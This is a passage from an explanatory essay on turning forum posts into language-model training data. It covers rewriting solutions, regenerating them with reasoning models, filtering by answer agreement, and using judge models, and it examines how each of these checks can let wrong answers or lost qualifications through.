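Fine-tuning on the original solutions clearly lowered scores on standard tests, while fine-tuning on the rewritten ones raised accuracy on every test. A correct human answer can therefore be a bad training example because it is too short. Fine-tuning on AoPS-Instruct raised Mathstral-7B's scores on two sets of competition problems, from 21.2% to 27.1% on OlympiadBench and from 15.9% to 19.9% on Omni-MATH.

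Some of this gain could have come from the rewriting model rather than the forum's solutions. To test this, Mahdavi and colleagues used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters to rewrite the solutions. This small model scored 55.0% on MATH, a set of easier competition problems. Training on the rewritten solutions raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's score from 47.1% to 61.0%, above that of the small model. The forum's solutions probably caused the improvement, though a comparison with solutions that the small model generated without them would have been stronger evidence.

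Nobody checked whether the answers in the training set were right, but Mahdavi and colleagues did filter a test set that they built from newer threads. They had two models rewrite each solution separately and removed 1,553 of 5,416 questions (29%) because the final answers didn't match. Graduate students then checked 386 of the remaining questions. They marked 92% of the answers as correct and 5% as wrong, and judged the other 3% unsuited to a single final answer.

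Even these checks mostly measured whether the models had copied the forum faithfully, because both models worked from the same solution and the students compared the result with the original posts. If reply 2 had been the only answer in the invented thread, two careful rewrites would have ended in 46, and a student who followed the instructions could have marked that answer correct.

### Solving the problems again

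*AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's OpenMathReasoning dataset, which takes only problems and final answers from the same forum. The researchers extracted 540,000 usable problems from 620,000 discussions, then used two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to generate 5.2 million solutions. They deleted the 38% that did not reach the expected answer, leaving 3.2 million.

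The expected answer came from the forum for only 190,000 problems. The pipeline found no answer in the thread for another 90,000, and the other 260,000 were proof requests that a model had rewritten as questions with a final answer. For these 350,000 problems, 65% of the total, the pipeline treated the most common answer among the models' solutions as correct.

Without running code, the resulting 7-billion-parameter model solved 61.2% of the problems in AIME 2025, an American competition, compared with 38.6% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. An earlier 14-billion-parameter version, trained without the converted proofs, won an international contest for AI systems by solving 34 of 50 unpublished problems.

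*Nemotron-Math* (Du, Toshniwal and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, extended the method to Math Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, using only data dumps released before Stack Exchange restricted their use in July 2024. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote all the solutions. The choice of model to write the solutions made a large difference. The paper compared training on gpt-oss-120b's solutions with training on OpenMathReasoning's, which came from a recent version of R1, using the same 50,000 AoPS problems and equal numbers of solutions. The model trained on gpt-oss-120b's solutions solved 77.1% of AIME 2025 problems, and the other solved 59.4%.

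The choice of questions also affects test scores. When Du and colleagues replaced half of the AoPS examples with examples from Stack Exchange, scores rose on a more varied test in all six settings they tried, and stayed steady or rose slightly on competition problems.

### When a wrong reference survives

Du and colleagues check the forum's answer to each problem by generating 16 careful solutions. If none agrees with the forum, they replace its answer with the most common answer among the 16. They checked some of these cases by hand and found that the forum's answer was typically garbled or incomplete.

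The rule works less well for ordinary mistakes, because it keeps a wrong answer if even one solution matches it. If the model makes the same mistake as the forum user in 10% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 16 solutions matches is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. The final step then deletes every solution that disagrees with the reference, so the training data for that question contains only solutions with the mistake.

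Removing easy problems can raise the share of problems with wrong reference answers. Du and colleagues dropped every problem that the model solved in more than 80% of quick attempts, which cut the Stack Exchange set from 651,000 to 262,000. A problem with a wrong reference answer looks very hard, because right solutions count as failures. If 5% of the reference answers were wrong and all of those problems remained, their share would rise to about 12%. The effect on training would be smaller than that share suggests, since few solutions reach a wrong reference answer.

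For *DeepMath-103K*, He, Liang and colleagues (2025) started with 2.87 million questions, largely from Math Stack Exchange, and removed those that were too easy, resembled test questions or lacked a verifiable answer. For each of the 95,000 that remained, DeepSeek-R1 had reached the same final answer in three separate solutions. The work required $138,000 in GPT-4o fees and 127,000 hours of GPU time, or about $1.45 and 1.3 hours per question kept.

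Solutions can agree on an answer even when the question contains an error. The example in the paper asks for an integral around an ellipse and says that the formula is undefined at (0, 1), but the denominator, (x − 1)² + y², is zero at (1, 0). All three solutions still gave the same answer.

### What each check can catch

Comparing final answers takes little effort and is reliable, but it works only for questions that have a final answer. A forum question such as "Should I learn statistics before machine learning?" has none. Even in research mathematics, this requirement excludes many problems. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) describes a set of 633 problems with answers, of which only 300 remained after the researchers required answers that a computer algebra program could read.

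Running code makes it possible to check answers to many programming questions, provided that someone writes a good test. The asker's test in the Python thread was too easy, but a harder one can also mislead. On a list with two different names, `list(set(items))` would still return the right order by luck about half the time. With five different names, it would do so only about once in 120 runs. Ordinary tests miss some faults entirely. For example, code that accepts every security certificate passes any test that only checks whether the connection succeeds.

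Checking whether a model's samples agree requires neither a reference answer nor a test. It works when the model's mistakes are scattered, because no single wrong answer is likely to outnumber the right one, but it fails when most samples contain the same mistake. If a model makes one particular mistake 60% of the time and is otherwise right, that mistake wins a majority among 16 samples 72% of the time, and the right answer does so only 14% of the time. Requiring three samples to agree doesn't solve the problem. All three are wrong 21.6% of the time and right 6.4% of the time, so 77% of the answers that pass are wrong.

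Developers usually use a model to judge answers to open-ended questions. The *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes using rules or programs to score most reinforcement learning tasks and a strong judge model to score those with no definite check. A judge model does well at deciding whether 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer, but deciding whether someone should change jobs or how to treat a rash is much harder. On such questions, it may give the highest score to the answer that sounds most like a chatbot's.

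Judges are more useful when they identify a specific fault. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024), which included questions from Reddit's r/ELI5 in its tests, telling a model exactly where an answer went wrong led to better corrections than a general request to improve it. Good answers may not need rewriting. In *FINEST* (2026), which covers sensitive topics, GPT-4o's rewrites usually improved on another model's responses, but in one case the originals did better.

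Another approach turns text that a program cannot check into multiple-choice questions that it can. In *Golden Goose* (2026), a language model hides an important step in a text and writes plausible wrong alternatives, and the model in training has to pick the original step. The method produced more than 700,000 tasks in mathematics, programming and science. However, the check works only if the source is right. If the source were answer A in the Python thread and the hidden word were `set`, training would reward the model for choosing `set` over `dict.fromkeys`.

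*A Mathematical Forum Platform for Collaborative Problem Solving and Dataset Generation for AI Reasoning* (2026) proposes a new forum that would produce training data continuously, still using votes and accepted answers to measure quality. This would avoid the work of checking answers, but the data would keep the voters' biases.

### Using a post to judge answers

A post can also help to judge a model's answers when no exact check exists. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, proposed a method called PUGC that works as follows:

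1. A language model reads a post and writes a question that the post could answer.
2. The same model checks whether the post contains enough information to answer it, and discards the question if not.
3. The model in training writes several answers.
4. A judge model scores them with the original post as a reference.
5. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair for DPO.

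The model being trained generates both answers, which suits preference training, as Lambert reports. The calculation does not use votes, and the model does not have to imitate the forum post.

Tan and colleagues used 60,000 texts from a large public collection that includes Stack Exchange as well as general web pages and code. Training raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 17.1% to 35.9%. The same training with UltraFeedback questions and no reference text raised it to 26.6%.

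The posts account for only part of the gain. When the judge scored the answers without the post, the win rate was still 31.1%. With an unrelated post as the reference, the win rate fell to 16.7%, slightly below the original model's. The judge also agreed with GPT-4-Turbo more often when it had the right post (65.6% compared with 55.2%). None of these figures measures whether the answers were true. On school mathematics and debugging, the trained model did worse than the original.

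Their own example shows that this kind of processing can remove useful qualifications. A user writes that "in my experience" a cast-iron pan is the best way to cook a steak, adds that a grill gives a great char, and says that an oven is fine for finishing the meat. In the preferred answer, the pan is simply the best method, and the others can't match its sear. Readers can no longer tell that this is one cook's opinion, or when another method might be good enough.

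Rewriting has a similar effect on style, because it replaces the writing habits of thousands of people with those of one model. Using several models helps a little. When Yue and colleagues mixed refinements from two models, the average score on five tests was 52.7, compared with 50.6 and 51.8 when they used each model's refinements alone.

First-hand knowledge is harder to protect. A majority vote among generated answers could replace the one reply from a user who had found out why a particular laptop overheats, just as a panel of reward models could delete an expert's correction.
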